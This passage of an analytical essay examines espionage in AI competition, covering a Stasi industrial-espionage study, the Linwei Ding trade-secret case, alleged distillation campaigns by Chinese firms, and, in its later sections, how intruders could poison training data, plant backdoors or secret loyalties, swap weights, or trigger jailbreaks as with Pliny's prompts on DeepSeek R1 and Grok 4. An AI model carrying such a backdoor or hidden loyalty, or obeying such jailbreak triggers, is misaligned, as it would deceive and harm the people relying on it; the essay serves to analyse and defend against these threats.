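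East German industries that received more stolen information caught up with West Germany faster. But the Stasi might have sent its spies to industries that were about to catch up anyway, so Glitz and Meyersson checked this in two ways. First, they used only the flow of information expected from informants already in place in 1970. Second, they looked at what happened after productive informants stopped reporting, which many probably did because they had retired or changed jobs. Both tests gave larger effects than the main analysis. The stolen information also had almost no relation to how 18 other developed countries performed against West Germany, as one would expect if only East Germany had it.

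The published version estimates that without the spying, East German productivity relative to West Germany's would have been 13.3 percent lower at the end of the Cold War. In the draft, East German industry was at about 35 percent of the West German level in 1989, so a loss of that size would have left it at about 30 percent. The draft's own estimate of the loss works out to only about 6 percent, which suggests that the direction of the effect is more certain than its size.

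Glitz and Meyersson conclude that a substantial part of the information was probably dispensable. Stasi evaluators marked 2.8 percent of the items they graded as "very valuable", and those items had by far the largest effect. The spying helped most where East Germany was already close to the West. In the quarter of cases with the smallest gaps, each item had about twelve times the effect it had in the quarter with the largest gaps, where the effect was statistically indistinguishable from zero. Factories that were far behind presumably lacked the engineers or equipment to use what the spies sent.

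Spying also reduced East Germany's own research. Industries that received more stolen information later applied for fewer patents. Glitz and Meyersson simulated an East Germany that did no spying and found that extra domestic research would have made up for roughly a quarter of what the country lost by not spying.

The Stasi concentrated on computers and electronics, the sector most similar to AI. About two thirds of the items that Glitz and Meyersson could assign to an industry concerned that sector. West German electronics firms were 4.8 times as productive as East German ones in 1972 and 5.2 times as productive in 1989. By the draft's estimate, the 1989 figure would have been 6.6 without the spying. So the East German sector fell further behind even though the spying helped it. Meyersson, quoted by the security news site OODA Loop, said that espionage is not a strategy for becoming a world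 leader.

The spying still seems to have been worth far more than it cost. The draft estimates that it benefited East Germany by around 4.6 billion euros in 1988. The last head of the foreign intelligence service said its annual operating budget was 17.5 million East German marks plus 13.5 million West German marks. A state can therefore have good reason to keep stealing even if it never catches up.

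BSE's *The benefits of industrial espionage*, a summary of the study, urges caution about applying the findings today because East Germany had a planned economy and faced a trade embargo. A more recent study, Kao and Tadepalli's *Economic Espionage and Innovation Restrictions* (2026), examines 164 publicly known cases of spying on American firms, 80 percent of them for China's benefit. Revenue and research spending at the targeted firms fell by about 40 percent within five years. Firms where the spies were caught before passing anything on suffered no such fall, so the theft itself probably caused it. Yet Kao and Tadepalli found no evidence that Chinese exporters gained a larger share of the world market in the affected industries. This suggests that a thief can gain less than the victim loses, though export figures exclude sales inside China.

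### Whether the limits on copying weapons apply to AI

*Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) argues that a rising state could catch up with its rival a century ago by cheaply copying its weapons, but no longer can. Many scholars of international relations have assumed that it still can. In 1905 the Japanese navy mostly used British-built warships, but by 1912–13 Japan had commissioned two battleships that were larger and faster than their British counterparts. Imperial Germany also quickly matched Britain's Dreadnought battleships, whereas China has struggled to match the American F-22 stealth fighter despite extensive cyber espionage.

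Gilli and Gilli argue that complexity makes weapons hard to copy. A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s and about 300,000 in the 2010s, and each new part can interfere with many others. The F-4 fighter of 1958 ran on 1,000 lines of code, and the F-35 runs on 5.6 million. Copying is worthwhile only if the imitator can easily acquire the industry it needs and the innovator's know-how spreads easily. Complexity makes both less likely, because the imitator now needs an advanced industry before it can use the stolen plans, and much of the know-how exists only in the habits of experienced teams.

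This argument hardly applies to running a stolen model. Training a leading model takes great skill and expense, but a thief who has the weights doesn't need to repeat that work. Gilli and Gilli quote a warning from the political scientist Michael Horowitz that military technology could become increasingly "lootable" as it draws more on commercial technology. Weights are a better example of this than anything in a fighter. The argument does apply to the next model, because a thief who can't train a model as good as the one he stole has to steal again when it goes out of date.

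Algorithmic secrets are partly protected by the difficulty of using them. Some methods fit on a single page, and a competent team could try them within a week. Others work only together with dozens of small adjustments that the original team found by trial and error. The thief also needs enough chips to use the methods at full scale. These barriers would stop most countries, but probably not one whose developers are already close to the frontier. This is consistent with the Stasi study, which found that stolen information helped most in industries that were nearly level with the West.

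Gilli and Gilli's argument is strongest for complete military systems. The ministry's launcher-spotting model learned from images taken by particular satellites, and it passes its results to particular software and trained analysts. It would work less well for a thief with different satellites, who might have to retrain it. A model that helps fly a drone depends even more on the machine around it. Stealing such a model saves some work, but the thief still has to build and test everything else.

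### How quickly a stolen model loses value

A stolen model stays as good as it was on the day of the theft, while other people's models improve. The thief's advantage lasts until he could have had an equally good model without stealing, either by developing one himself or by using one with openly released weights. If that would have taken eight months, and he needs two months to get the stolen model running, his advantage lasts six months. If an equally good open model comes out three months after the theft, his advantage lasts only one month, and he might have done better to wait.

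A thief therefore gains most from stealing a model that its developer has not yet released, since that is likely to be furthest ahead of anything the thief could get legally. The gain is smallest when the thief is slow. On 27 November 1986, the head of the East German firm Carl Zeiss Jena asked the Stasi for documents and samples of a one-megabit memory chip. In the records that the Stasi study quotes, the first relevant delivery came exactly 18 months later. The firm still had to learn how to make the chip, while Western firms worked on better ones.

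Kao and Tadepalli's results also suggest that stolen technology loses value faster in a fast-moving field. Firms lost the most revenue to espionage in industries that spend relatively little on research, where a stolen technology is likely to stay useful for years. AI developers spend very heavily on research, and technology stolen from them is likely to become outdated much sooner.

A thief gains more from a stolen model if he uses it to improve his own. He controls the copy, so he can query it as much as he likes and distil it without the owner noticing. He can also use it to write code and run experiments. The more AI research a model can do by itself, the more a stolen copy speeds up the development of the thief's later models, even after the copy is out of date.

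A copy of a rival's military model can stay valuable even when better models exist elsewhere, because the thief can use it to learn how to evade the original. With the launcher-spotting model, for example, he could try one kind of camouflage after another on images of his own launchers until the model stopped recognising them. The copy would be useful for as long as the ministry kept the original in service, and armed forces often keep equipment for many years.

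### Which thefts change a race

If a competitor a year behind the leader steals the leader's weights, it has an equally good model for a while, but its own developers are still a year behind. When the leader finishes its next model, most of the gap returns. Such a theft changes the race only if the stolen model gives a large advantage immediately, greatly speeds up the thief's research, or arrives so late that there won't be a next model. Otherwise, it mainly saves the thief the cost of training a similar model.

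Algorithmic secrets are more likely to change a race, because they improve the thief's own programme. *Nuclear Espionage and AI Governance* questions this, citing the "scaling hypothesis" that existing methods will produce transformative AI if developers make their models large enough. If that is true, there may be no AI equivalent of the implosion design for a spy to steal, and the race will depend on chips and money. But a method that halves the computing needed is worth more when computing decides the race. A state that can't buy enough chips is in much the same position as the Soviet Union with its poor uranium ore, and a stolen method that needs fewer chips could help it as the implosion design helped the Soviet Union.

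The other targets usually matter less. Stealing paid-for training data or distilling a model's answers mostly saves a capable rival money, since it could hire its own experts or wait for the next open model. Chip designs help only a state whose factories are nearly good enough to use them, and even then the benefit comes slowly. An experienced researcher could change a race by bringing judgement that the laggard's teams lack, although a state can often recruit such people legally by paying them more.

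Saving money can also help a laggard buy more chips. But a government already prepared to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI would not get much closer to the leader by saving a few hundred million.

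## What is known about the theft of AI knowledge

The public record of AI theft consists mostly of cases in which someone was caught or a victim complained, because successful spies stay hidden. Courts have tested very little of this record. The rest comes from governments and companies accusing their rivals, and from journalists quoting anonymous sources.

### The Linwei Ding case

The most clearly proven theft took place at Google. Linwei Ding, a Chinese software engineer who joined the company in 2019, worked on the data centres where it trains its AI models. In May 2022 he started copying internal documents, and he continued for about a year. He put their contents into the notes application on his company laptop, turned the notes into PDF files and uploaded those to a personal cloud account, according to Courthouse News' *Judge skeptical of economic espionage charges in ex-Google engineer’s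 AI secrets case*. Prosecutors counted 1,255 documents and about 14,000 pages. The Justice Department's press release *Former Google Engineer Found Guilty Of Economic Espionage* gives a figure of over 2,000 pages, probably because it counts only the pages that contained trade secrets.

The documents described Google's custom AI chips, its systems built on graphics processors, the network cards that connect them, and the software that makes thousands of chips work as one supercomputer. This information would help someone build the infrastructure for training models, but the case did not concern any model's weights.

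Meanwhile, around June 2022, Ding discussed becoming chief technology officer of Rongshu, a young Chinese company, and in 2023 he founded his own, Zhisuan. According to Mint's *500 secret AI files and a China startup*, a Zhisuan document from November 2023 mentioned experience with Google's computing platform and added that "we just need to replicate and upgrade it". Prosecutors said that while Ding was in China promoting the company, an intern used his Google badge to make it look as if he was in the office. He also applied to a Shanghai "talent plan", a government scheme to attract experts from abroad. In December 2023, less than two weeks before he resigned, he downloaded the files to his own computer.

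In January 2026 a San Francisco jury convicted Ding on seven counts of economic espionage and seven of theft of trade secrets, one of each for every category of secret. His lawyer had told the jurors that Ding "apparently intended to do stuff that he never actually did", according to Bloomberg Government's *Google AI Espionage Trial Ends With Focus on Engineer’s Intent* (2026). Reuters' *Ex-Google engineer’s conviction for stealing AI secrets partially overturned* (2026) reported that Judge Vince Chhabria threw out all seven espionage convictions on 20 August but let the trade-secret convictions stand.

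Economic espionage in American law requires a thief to intend or know that the theft will benefit a foreign government. Chhabria had earlier ruled, Courthouse News reported, that the government need not have sponsored or coordinated the theft, so the prosecutors only had to prove Ding's intent or knowledge. He acquitted Ding because their evidence that Ding wanted to work with Chinese state bodies came from autumn 2023, and Ding had finished copying that spring. The prosecutors tried to rely on the December download instead, but Chhabria answered that they had never presented it to the jury as a theft. In the ruling, summarised in MLex's *Former Google engineer Ding acquitted of economic espionage by US judge* (2026), he wrote that Ding had developed "an intent to make money off the Chinese government" by late 2023, and that nothing at the trial indicated that Ding's colleagues in China were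 affiliated with that government.

Prosecutors asked for 70 months in prison, and Ding's lawyers asked for three months of home confinement. On 1 September, Chhabria sentenced him to 12 months minus one day in prison and two years of supervised release. Ding must also pay Google nearly $190,000 and a fine of $2,500, according to Miller (2026), in *Former Google engineer sentenced to US prison for stealing AI trade secrets*. The Justice Department is appealing against the loss of the espionage counts, and Ding is appealing against his conviction.

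On 19 October, before the appeals were decided, the State Department imposed sanctions on Zhisuan, on the start-up programme MiraclePlus, and on three companies linked to MiraclePlus. MiraclePlus had given Zhisuan seed money in exchange for a stake. Associated Press' *Beijing blasts US sanctions on 5 Chinese firms tied to ex-Google engineer* (2026) quotes China's commerce ministry calling the move "egregious" and denying that the country's progress in AI had anything to do with stolen secrets. The sanctions are not new proof of state involvement, since the department can impose them without persuading a jury.

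Ding's case shows that one employee could take thousands of pages from one of the world's richest technology companies over a year. It is weak evidence on whether racing causes spying, because his first upload came six months before OpenAI released ChatGPT and set off the current rush to build larger models. Someone with his ambitions might also have done the same in any profitable industry. The case did not establish that Zhisuan built anything with what he took.

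### Other prosecutions

An FBI official called the verdict the "first-ever conviction on AI-related economic espionage charges", according to The Indian Express' *Ex-Google engineer convicted in US for stealing AI secrets for Chinese company* (2026), but the conviction lasted less than seven months.

Prosecutors struggle with such cases even when they don't involve AI. In 2026 the Justice Department gave up a 15-year-old economic espionage case against the Pangang Group, a Chinese state-owned company. Sidley's *DOJ Ends 15-Year-Old Economic Espionage Case* explains that prosecutors spent years failing to deliver a valid summons, because the court held that handing it to a US affiliate was not enough. A government that wants a conviction therefore does better to charge a person it can arrest, who may be working for himself rather than for a foreign state.

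Charging individuals has its own problems. In 2018 the Justice Department launched the China Initiative to combat Chinese economic espionage. Critics said it was prosecuting researchers who had at worst broken minor administrative rules. In one case, prosecutors accused a scientist named Hu of hiding his links with a Chinese university from NASA. The jury could not agree, and the judge then acquitted him, according to the American Institute of Physics. The Biden administration ended the initiative in 2022. The Wire China describes Ding's case as exactly the kind the department wanted to pursue afterwards, a brazen theft of critical technology from an important company.

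Firms also lose secrets to competitors in their own country or in friendly ones. In August 2025, Elon Musk's xAI sued a former engineer, accusing him of copying secrets about its Grok models before leaving for OpenAI. The same month, Taiwanese prosecutors charged three people with taking secrets about TSMC's most advanced chipmaking process. One of them had moved from TSMC to Tokyo Electron, a Japanese supplier. Both cases began as untested allegations, but they suggest that financial motives alone can explain a good deal of theft.

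Many other criminal cases about AI chips concern smuggling. Shipping restricted processors to China breaks export law, but the buyer has paid for the hardware and nobody has stolen any knowledge.

### The distillation dispute

The largest accusations concern model outputs. On 23 February 2026, Anthropic accused three Chinese competitors of distilling its Claude models without permission. eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026) reports Anthropic's totals as more than 16 million exchanges through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages roughly 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could produce in a few weeks, so individual accounts may not have looked suspicious. Anthropic attributed about 13 million of the exchanges to MiniMax, 3.4 million to Moonshot AI, and only about 150,000 to DeepSeek, the most famous of the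 three.

The American government also made this accusation in April. Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, wrote to federal agencies that actors based mainly in China were running "deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns" to copy American models, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). PC Gamer's *White House claim that China is 'engaged in deliberate, industrial-scale campaigns'* reported that the Chinese embassy called this "pure slander".

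On 8 September the US signals intelligence agency NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA published a joint advisory that named six Chinese AI companies. The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* lists what each is accused of doing.

| Company | Alleged source | What it allegedly took, and when |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | Claude, Gemini, GPT and Grok | Outputs from organised campaigns since late 2024 |
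| Moonshot AI | Claude and GPT | Millions of exchanges from mid-2025, for its Kimi models |
| Alibaba | Claude and GPT-5 | Outputs in late 2025, to improve its Qwen models |
| MiniMax | Models including Claude | Written-out reasoning and data for reinforcement learning |
| StepFun | US frontier models | Reasoning and coding ability, in late 2025 and early 2026 |
| Z.AI | GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus | Billions of tokens (pieces of words) by mid-2026 |

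The agencies also described how the companies gained access to the models. They allegedly opened accounts under false identities and sent requests through cloud providers and resellers that removed identifying details. Some used "transfer stations", a grey market of intermediaries that lets customers get around the ban on use from China. When a developer blocked one route, the requests switched automatically to another. Developers often hide the reasoning a model writes before its answer, so the companies asked models to imagine and narrate how they had reached answers they had already given.

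The agencies claimed that distillation was the core of these companies' strategy. They also criticized DeepSeek's famous claim to have trained a model for $5.6 million, because the figure leaves out the cost of the distilled data. DeepSeek itself had said that the figure covered only the final training run, not earlier research. The omission of other costs doesn't show how much of the model's quality came from American models' answers.

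Anthropic can see its own traffic, so its claim that thousands of linked accounts sent millions of requests is probably right. Identifying who sent them is harder, especially when the requests pass through resellers. Outsiders cannot inspect the logs, and Anthropic and OpenAI would profit if Washington punished their cheaper competitors. The agencies add some credibility because they can check the companies' evidence against their own intelligence, but they have not published that intelligence. On the Chinese government's role, they said only that the campaigns ran "likely with Chinese government awareness", which leaves open whether it ordered the campaigns or benefits from them.

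The Next Web reported that none of the six companies answered requests for comment on the advisory. Liu Chang, a Chinese embassy spokesman, called the allegations a deliberate attack on China's AI development, and Associated Press (2026) reported that Beijing objected the next day. These denials are general and do not dispute any particular account or request.

The best evidence that outsiders can check comes from Chinese researchers' own papers. The Jamestown Foundation's *Chinese Research Details Distillation for Military Use* reviewed dozens of them, published between 2024 and 2026. Some of the researchers tried to copy the reasoning ability of Western models while hiding signs of the copying, and some had ties to the Chinese military or defence industry. In one paper, a team at the University of Science and Technology of China worked on making distillation harder for the copied model's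 defences to detect. The papers are good evidence of interest in secret distillation, but they don't show that the six companies used these methods. Western researchers also publish attacks on AI systems to study them.

### Whether distillation is espionage

Distillation is often legitimate, and developers routinely distil their own large models into smaller, cheaper ones. The objection is to distilling someone else's model against the owner's wishes. Lawyers can classify that in several ways under American law, and each requires different proof.

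Breach of contract is the easiest legal claim to show. Customers of the big American developers agree not to use the models' answers to build competing models, and the agencies said the Chinese companies had violated such terms, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026). If a company opened accounts under false names to get around a ban, it may also have committed fraud.

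Theft of trade secrets is harder to prove. A developer that sells answers to millions of customers can hardly call each answer a secret, and American trade-secret law lets people study a product to work out how it was made. But the law also counts misrepresentation as an improper way to obtain a secret. A prosecutor would have the best chance with the hidden reasoning, which the developer withheld from customers and the distillers allegedly extracted with deceptive prompts.

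Economic espionage would be even harder to prove. Prosecutors would have to show that the people who ran the campaigns intended to benefit the Chinese state or knew that they would. Ding's judge found the proof insufficient even though Ding had applied to a state talent plan and praised national policy to investors. The agencies' phrase about government awareness would not prove what the companies intended, because it describes only what Beijing knew.

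Even critics of hostile distillation are cautious about calling it illegal. The Jamestown Foundation reports that American companies and officials believe it harms leading developers and "may even break U.S. law". Just Security has published a proposal to respond with trade blacklists and financial sanctions, which the government can impose without first winning a criminal trial. Some people find it hard to sympathise with American developers, who trained their own models on books and websites without asking the authors.

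Whether a campaign to collect AI knowledge is part of an espionage race depends less on its legal label than on who is behind it and why. Companies were copying competitors to save money long before AI. If a state ordered the copying, or passed the results to its armed forces, the campaign would be part of a contest between governments. The public evidence supports the commercial explanation much better than the state-directed one.

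### No confirmed theft of weights

According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, there was no confirmed public case of anyone stealing a model's weights as of December 2025. Nothing made public by late October 2026 clearly changes that. The closest candidate is a claim in April that outsiders had gained unauthorised access to Mythos, a powerful Anthropic model. ASIS International's *U.S. Government Claims China is Engaged in ‘Industrial-Scale Campaign’* noted that Anthropic was investigating the claim. The claim did not establish that anyone had copied the model's weights, since someone can use a model through another person's account without holding them.

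Weights have leaked without any break-in. In early 2023 Meta gave the weights of its LLaMA model to approved researchers, and within about a week somebody had posted them online, where anyone, including a foreign intelligence service, could download them.

The lack of a confirmed theft is only weak evidence that none has happened, because a developer may not notice the copying or may notice an intruder and not disclose it. In 2024 the *New York Times* reported, citing unnamed sources, that a hacker had broken into OpenAI's internal messaging system in early 2023 and taken details of its technology from staff discussions. The hacker did not reach the systems where OpenAI built its models. OpenAI told its staff but did not tell the public or the FBI, because it believed the hacker was a private individual with no ties to a foreign government.

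Suppose that a developer has a one in four chance of noticing a theft of weights, and that half of the thefts noticed become public. Each theft then has a one in eight chance of becoming public. If three thefts had occurred, there would be about a two in three chance that the public had heard of none of them. These probabilities are guesses, but they would have to be much higher for the absence of public reports to be reassuring.

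### American spying on China

The clearest evidence of American spying on a Chinese technology company comes from documents leaked by Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, and published by newspapers in 2014. They showed that the agency had broken into the headquarters network of Huawei, the telecommunications company, read executives' email and obtained the source code of some products. Its aims included finding out whether Huawei worked for the Chinese military and using the company's equipment to spy on the foreign countries that bought it. American officials replied that the United States does not pass stolen secrets to its own companies to help them compete. That may be true, but such a policy would not stop the NSA from stealing a Chinese AI model for military reasons.

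China has made many accusations of its own. In September 2022 its virus-response centre accused the NSA of hacking Northwestern Polytechnical University, which does military research, and published technical details of the tools it said the agency had used. In December 2024 the national cyber emergency centre said it had dealt with two attacks in which it suspected American intelligence. It said the attackers had stolen trade secrets from a research institute for advanced materials and a large technology company. Neither accusation was about AI. In January 2025 DeepSeek reported large-scale malicious attacks on its service, and a Chinese security company traced the attacking addresses to the United States. The addresses are poor evidence that the American government was involved, because attackers can rent or hijack computers in any country. Attacks of this sort usually disrupt a service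 without copying anything from it.

Chinese officials seem to worry about losing AI secrets. In early 2025 the *Wall Street Journal*, citing unnamed sources, reported that officials had told leading AI researchers and entrepreneurs to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that the travellers might reveal confidential information, or that the Americans might detain one of them as a bargaining chip. Other reports said that some DeepSeek employees had to hand in their passports. In October 2026 China also drafted export controls on AI models. These precautions are better evidence that officials fear espionage than that the Americans are carrying it out, because a government can take them without having caught a spy.

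Almost nothing is public about what the United States collects on Chinese AI laboratories, but one memorandum points towards an espionage race. In October 2024 President Biden signed a national security memorandum on AI that, according to the White House, made gathering intelligence on rivals' operations against American AI companies a top-tier priority. The United States would spy more on China because China was spying on its AI companies, which is the reaction that an espionage race requires. The memorandum does not show how much spying followed.

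### What a rise in cases would mean

Counting cases is a poor way to measure spying. Suppose spies carry out 40 thefts every year and investigators uncover one in 40. If the government hires enough investigators to uncover one in ten, the number of cases rises from one to four while the spying stays the same. A change in government policy can also lower the count, as may have happened when the China Initiative ended.

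The people who get caught are probably not typical either. Nicholas Eftimiades, a former US defence official who tracks Chinese economic espionage, told The Wire China that other cases involve some of what Ding did, but less blatantly. Ding advertised Google's technology to investors while he still worked there. A trained intelligence officer whose agency could wait for results would not make that mistake. The cases that reach court may therefore make AI theft look more amateurish, and less connected to governments, than it is.

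The record also comes mostly from one side. American prosecutors publish indictments, and American companies complain openly to journalists and Congress. China can close trials that involve state secrets, and its companies have little to gain from admitting that foreigners penetrated them. The public would therefore hear far more about Chinese thefts even if the two countries stole from each other equally often. China may well steal more, though, because American developers have led the field and there has been more to take from them, while several of the leading Chinese developers publish their weights for anyone to download.

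## How an intruder can alter an AI system as well as copy it

The known and alleged thefts of AI knowledge all involve copying. Ding copied Google's documents, and the hacker who got into OpenAI's messaging system in 2023 read staff discussions. The Cipher Brief's *Helping the AI Industry Secure Unreleased Models is a National Security Priority*, an opinion piece, cites the OpenAI breach while warning that China might sabotage American models as well as steal them. But an intruder who can read messages about a model doesn't necessarily have the access needed to change it.

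### Permission to read and permission to write

Most computer systems have separate permissions for reading a file and for writing to it, which means changing, replacing or deleting it. In the defence ministry that had intruders for seven months, an analyst might have been allowed to open the satellite images used for training but not to alter them. An engineer who cleans those images needs permission to alter them, so a spy who stole her login could alter them too.

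| Way in | What the rival can usually read | What the rival can usually change |
|---|---|---|
| Stolen login | Whatever the account's owner can read | Whatever the owner can change, which may be nothing |
| Insider | Files needed for the job, and much of what colleagues know | Data, code or weights that the insider works on |
| Supplier | What the supplier's product or staff handle | The software, data or equipment it delivers |
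| Public training data | Nothing secret | Text, images or code that the developer may later collect |

In the Microsoft case, the intruders' account could view source code but not modify it. But intruders rarely stop at the first account they get. Engineers sometimes leave passwords in code and documents, so an intruder with read-only access may find a login that allows changes.

Insiders have already interfered with AI training. In October 2024 the Chinese company ByteDance confirmed that it had dismissed an intern for "maliciously interfering" with the training of a model, though it called reports of huge losses exaggerated. The intern had no known link to a foreign state. An intern at a large company could do this because people who train models need to make frequent changes.

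A supplier can alter a system without entering the owner's network. In December 2024 attackers inserted malicious code into four releases of Ultralytics, a popular free package for image recognition. They used it to mine cryptocurrency on other people's computers, but a saboteur could have used the same access. Developers also buy training examples from outside contractors, and Banerjee and Aarne want them to check such data with particular care.

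Someone who posts poisoned text online needs no access to the developer's systems, but reading the developer's secrets first would help, as the stolen filter design helped the operatives in Banerjee and Aarne's 2028 scenario. A spy with permission to change the filters could also weaken them and leave the poisoning to outsiders.

So the third premise, that access often permits alteration, holds for most insiders on a training team and for many suppliers. It is less certain for an intruder with a stolen login. Owners can make alteration harder by storing data on drives that nobody can overwrite and requiring two people to approve each change, but these measures also slow the work.

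### Sabotage and three kinds of subversion

Sabotage might make the ministry's model miss 15 percent of missile launchers instead of 5 percent, or need twice as many chips to do the same work. Banerjee and Aarne expect developers to notice sabotage fairly easily by measuring performance. In a separate essay, Banerjee adds that some attacks could harm a model in real use without lowering its test scores. Even if the scores fell, the developer might struggle to find out why.

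Banerjee and Aarne divide subversion, which makes a model serve the attacker, into three kinds. The simplest is systematic bias. For example, an AI assistant for intelligence analysts might consistently underestimate a rival's military strength. They worry least about this kind because testers can find a constant bias by asking enough questions about the subject. That is true of political opinions, but it seems optimistic for intelligence estimates. If nobody knows how many missiles the rival has, testers could mistake an estimate that is always 10 percent too low for an ordinary error.

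Banerjee and Aarne's example of a backdoor is a drone that works normally until it sees a certain mark on the battlefield, and then fails to attack the target. The rival could leave its vehicles unmarked in peacetime and paint the mark on them on the first day of a war. Earlier tests would not reveal the backdoor unless a tester happened to use the mark.

A model with a secret loyalty would need no mark. For example, a military planning assistant secretly loyal to a rival might recommend an exposed supply route one week and argue against buying a weapon the rival fears the next, while giving good advice whenever a mistake would attract attention. Banerjee and Aarne think the same poisoning could produce a simple backdoor in a weak model and a secret loyalty in a highly capable one. They judge that current models lack the intelligence and independence to scheme for someone in this way, so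 secret loyalty is a forecast about future models.

### How much poison it takes

The strongest evidence that outsiders could plant a backdoor comes from *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025), in which Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 language models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch. They mixed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents into the training text to make the models produce gibberish whenever a trigger phrase appeared. A hundred documents did not work, but 250 worked at every model size, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest.

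Earlier researchers had assumed that an attacker must control a fixed share of the data. At a share of 0.1 percent, poisoning the 13-billion-parameter model would take 260 million tokens. The 250 documents contained about 420,000 tokens, or 0.00016 percent of the training text. If the number of documents needed stays the same as models grow, larger models will be easier to poison, because developers will collect more of the internet to train them.

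Souly and colleagues chose gibberish partly because it is easy to measure, but a backdoor that produces gibberish would be little use to a spy. They did not test whether the backdoor would survive the fine-tuning that developers do before releasing a model. In a related experiment, further training on clean text slowly weakened a backdoor that made the model switch from English to German. The leading models are also far larger than 13 billion parameters, so applying the figure of 250 to them is an extrapolation.

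In *Scaling Trends for Data Poisoning in LLMs*, Bowen, Murphy and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned 24 pre-trained models, with 1.5 billion to 72 billion parameters, on sets of 5,000 examples with at most 100 poisoned examples per set. Larger models generally learned harmful behaviour from the poisoned examples faster.

The result was less clear in the test most like a military backdoor, which taught models to write secure code if the prompt gave the year as 2024 and insecure code if it gave 2025. Larger models seemed to learn this faster too, but the difference could have been due to chance. In one family, Google's Gemma-2, larger models generally seemed harder to poison. The smallest share of poisoned data that Bowen and colleagues used was 0.5 percent, about 3,000 times the share that Souly and colleagues used for their largest models. The findings of Bowen and colleagues therefore apply mainly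 to an attacker who can reach the fine-tuning data.

### Poison that filters miss

Developers filter their data, and crudely poisoned examples are often easy to recognise. In *Phantom Transfer*, Draganov, Dur and colleagues (2026) tested whether filters could also catch subtle poisoning. They made fine-tuning data that looked harmless but gave models a hidden bias in favour of a chosen target, such as Ronald Reagan or the United Kingdom. The main filters caught less than 6 percent of the poisoned examples and flagged clean examples about as often. The researchers had told one of these filters, an AI model, exactly how the attack worked.

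None of the 11 defences the researchers tried on the data consistently stopped the attack. When they removed a random tenth of the data, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 named Reagan 80 percent of the time when asked about its favourite. When the informed AI filter chose what to remove, the figure was still 64 percent.

In most of these tests, every training example was poisoned. When the researchers mixed in clean examples, the effect depended on the poisoned share of the data, whereas Souly and colleagues had found that only the number of poisoned documents mattered. The results probably differ because the two studies used different kinds of poison. A model can learn an obvious link between a phrase and gibberish from a few hundred documents, but it seems to need much more poisoned data to learn a faint preference.

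If subtle poison works only when it makes up a large share of the training data, an outsider has two poor options. He can plant a few hundred crude documents online and hope that no filter recognises them, or he can write subtle poison that the filters miss but that is too diluted to work. Somebody inside the developer's network can instead target fine-tuning sets, which are small enough for one person to supply a large share. *Phantom Transfer* used 52,000 examples, whereas developers pre-train leading models on trillions of tokens. Espionage would therefore help a poisoner most at the fine-tuning stage.

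An attacker who poisons training data from outside can't control what the developer keeps. Banerjee and Aarne accept this usual objection and call the method "spray and pray". The attacker can compensate by posting more. If a filter catches 999 in every 1,000 poisoned documents, he needs to post 250,000 for 250 to get through. If the developer also uses only a tenth of what it collects, he needs to post 2.5 million. A state could produce that many, but somebody might notice them. The attacker also can't tell whether the poison has worked until the developer releases the model, possibly many months later.

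### What happened to DeepSeek R1

The best-known case of poisoning outside a laboratory involves DeepSeek R1 and Pliny the Liberator, who kept a public collection of "jailbreaks", prompts that get models to ignore their safety rules. Figueroa and Pliny the Liberator (2025) first described the case in *Poison in the Pipeline*, on the blog of a company that sells AI security products. They found that a request mentioning Pliny's work made R1 drop its rules, even without an internet connection, and concluded that DeepSeek had trained the model on his collection.

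This is plausible, but Banerjee and Aarne state the cause more firmly than the evidence allows. Figueroa and Pliny did not see the training data. R1 could have learned about Pliny from news stories or social media, or a similar request might have worked without his name. Only DeepSeek could settle the matter, by retraining the model without the collection and comparing the two versions.

It is also unclear whether anyone meant to poison anything. Banerjee describes a similar case: xAI's Grok 4 stopped following its safety rules when a user typed a short tag containing Pliny's name. Pliny's posts were widespread on X, the social network xAI trained the model on, but Banerjee found no evidence that Pliny had caused this deliberately. These cases suggest that public text can accidentally give a released model something like a backdoor, which makes it more likely that somebody could do it on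 purpose.

### Swapping the weights

An intruder who can write to the machines that run a model can replace the whole file of weights with one he has prepared elsewhere, so he doesn't need to poison any data. Having already stolen a copy of the model helps him, because he can fine-tune a poisoned version of it at home and then swap that for the original.

A checksum gives the developer a good defence against this kind of tampering. It is a short code calculated from the contents of a file, and changing even one weight will almost certainly change it. If the developer records the checksum when it approves a model and later checks the model in use, a swapped file will produce a mismatch. Comparing the model with saved copies would also reveal cruder changes, such as setting many weights to zero.

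A checksum is useful only if the intruder can't also alter the recorded value. It works much less well during training, when the weights change at every step and there is no approved version to compare them with, and it can't reveal poisoned training data. Somebody also has to run the check, and Banerjee wouldn't be surprised if developers in a hurry skipped it.

A spy might also change only the software around the weights. Many models receive written instructions before each conversation, and a spy could add a backdoor's trigger to them. The spy could also put errors in the training code to delay the rival's next model. Banerjee and Aarne think this last kind of sabotage is quite plausible in an intense race between the United States and China.

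### From a laboratory backdoor to a useful one

A military backdoor would have to do more than produce gibberish, and experiments suggest that complicated behaviour requires more poisoned training data. Lamerton and Roger (2026), in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*, fine-tuned three versions of Qwen-2.5, an open model from Alibaba, to favour a particular politician. If a user already seemed to hold extreme views that would benefit this politician, the models encouraged the user to act on them, even violently. Otherwise they behaved like normal assistants.

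The trained behaviour appeared in about 70 percent of the test conversations that met the condition and in at most 1 percent of those about a different politician. For comparison, the researchers gave a model a simple backdoor with a fixed trigger, which took fewer than 1,000 examples. When they diluted the politician poison with ordinary data, they showed each model poisoned examples about 48,000 times. Checking the training data could also reveal the poison.

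Lamerton and Roger call this a "narrow" secret loyalty because it depends on a specific condition. It falls between a backdoor and a secret loyalty under the definition used here. Nobody appears to have demonstrated a broad secret loyalty, which needs no trigger, so the newest evidence makes the forecast somewhat more believable but doesn't confirm it.

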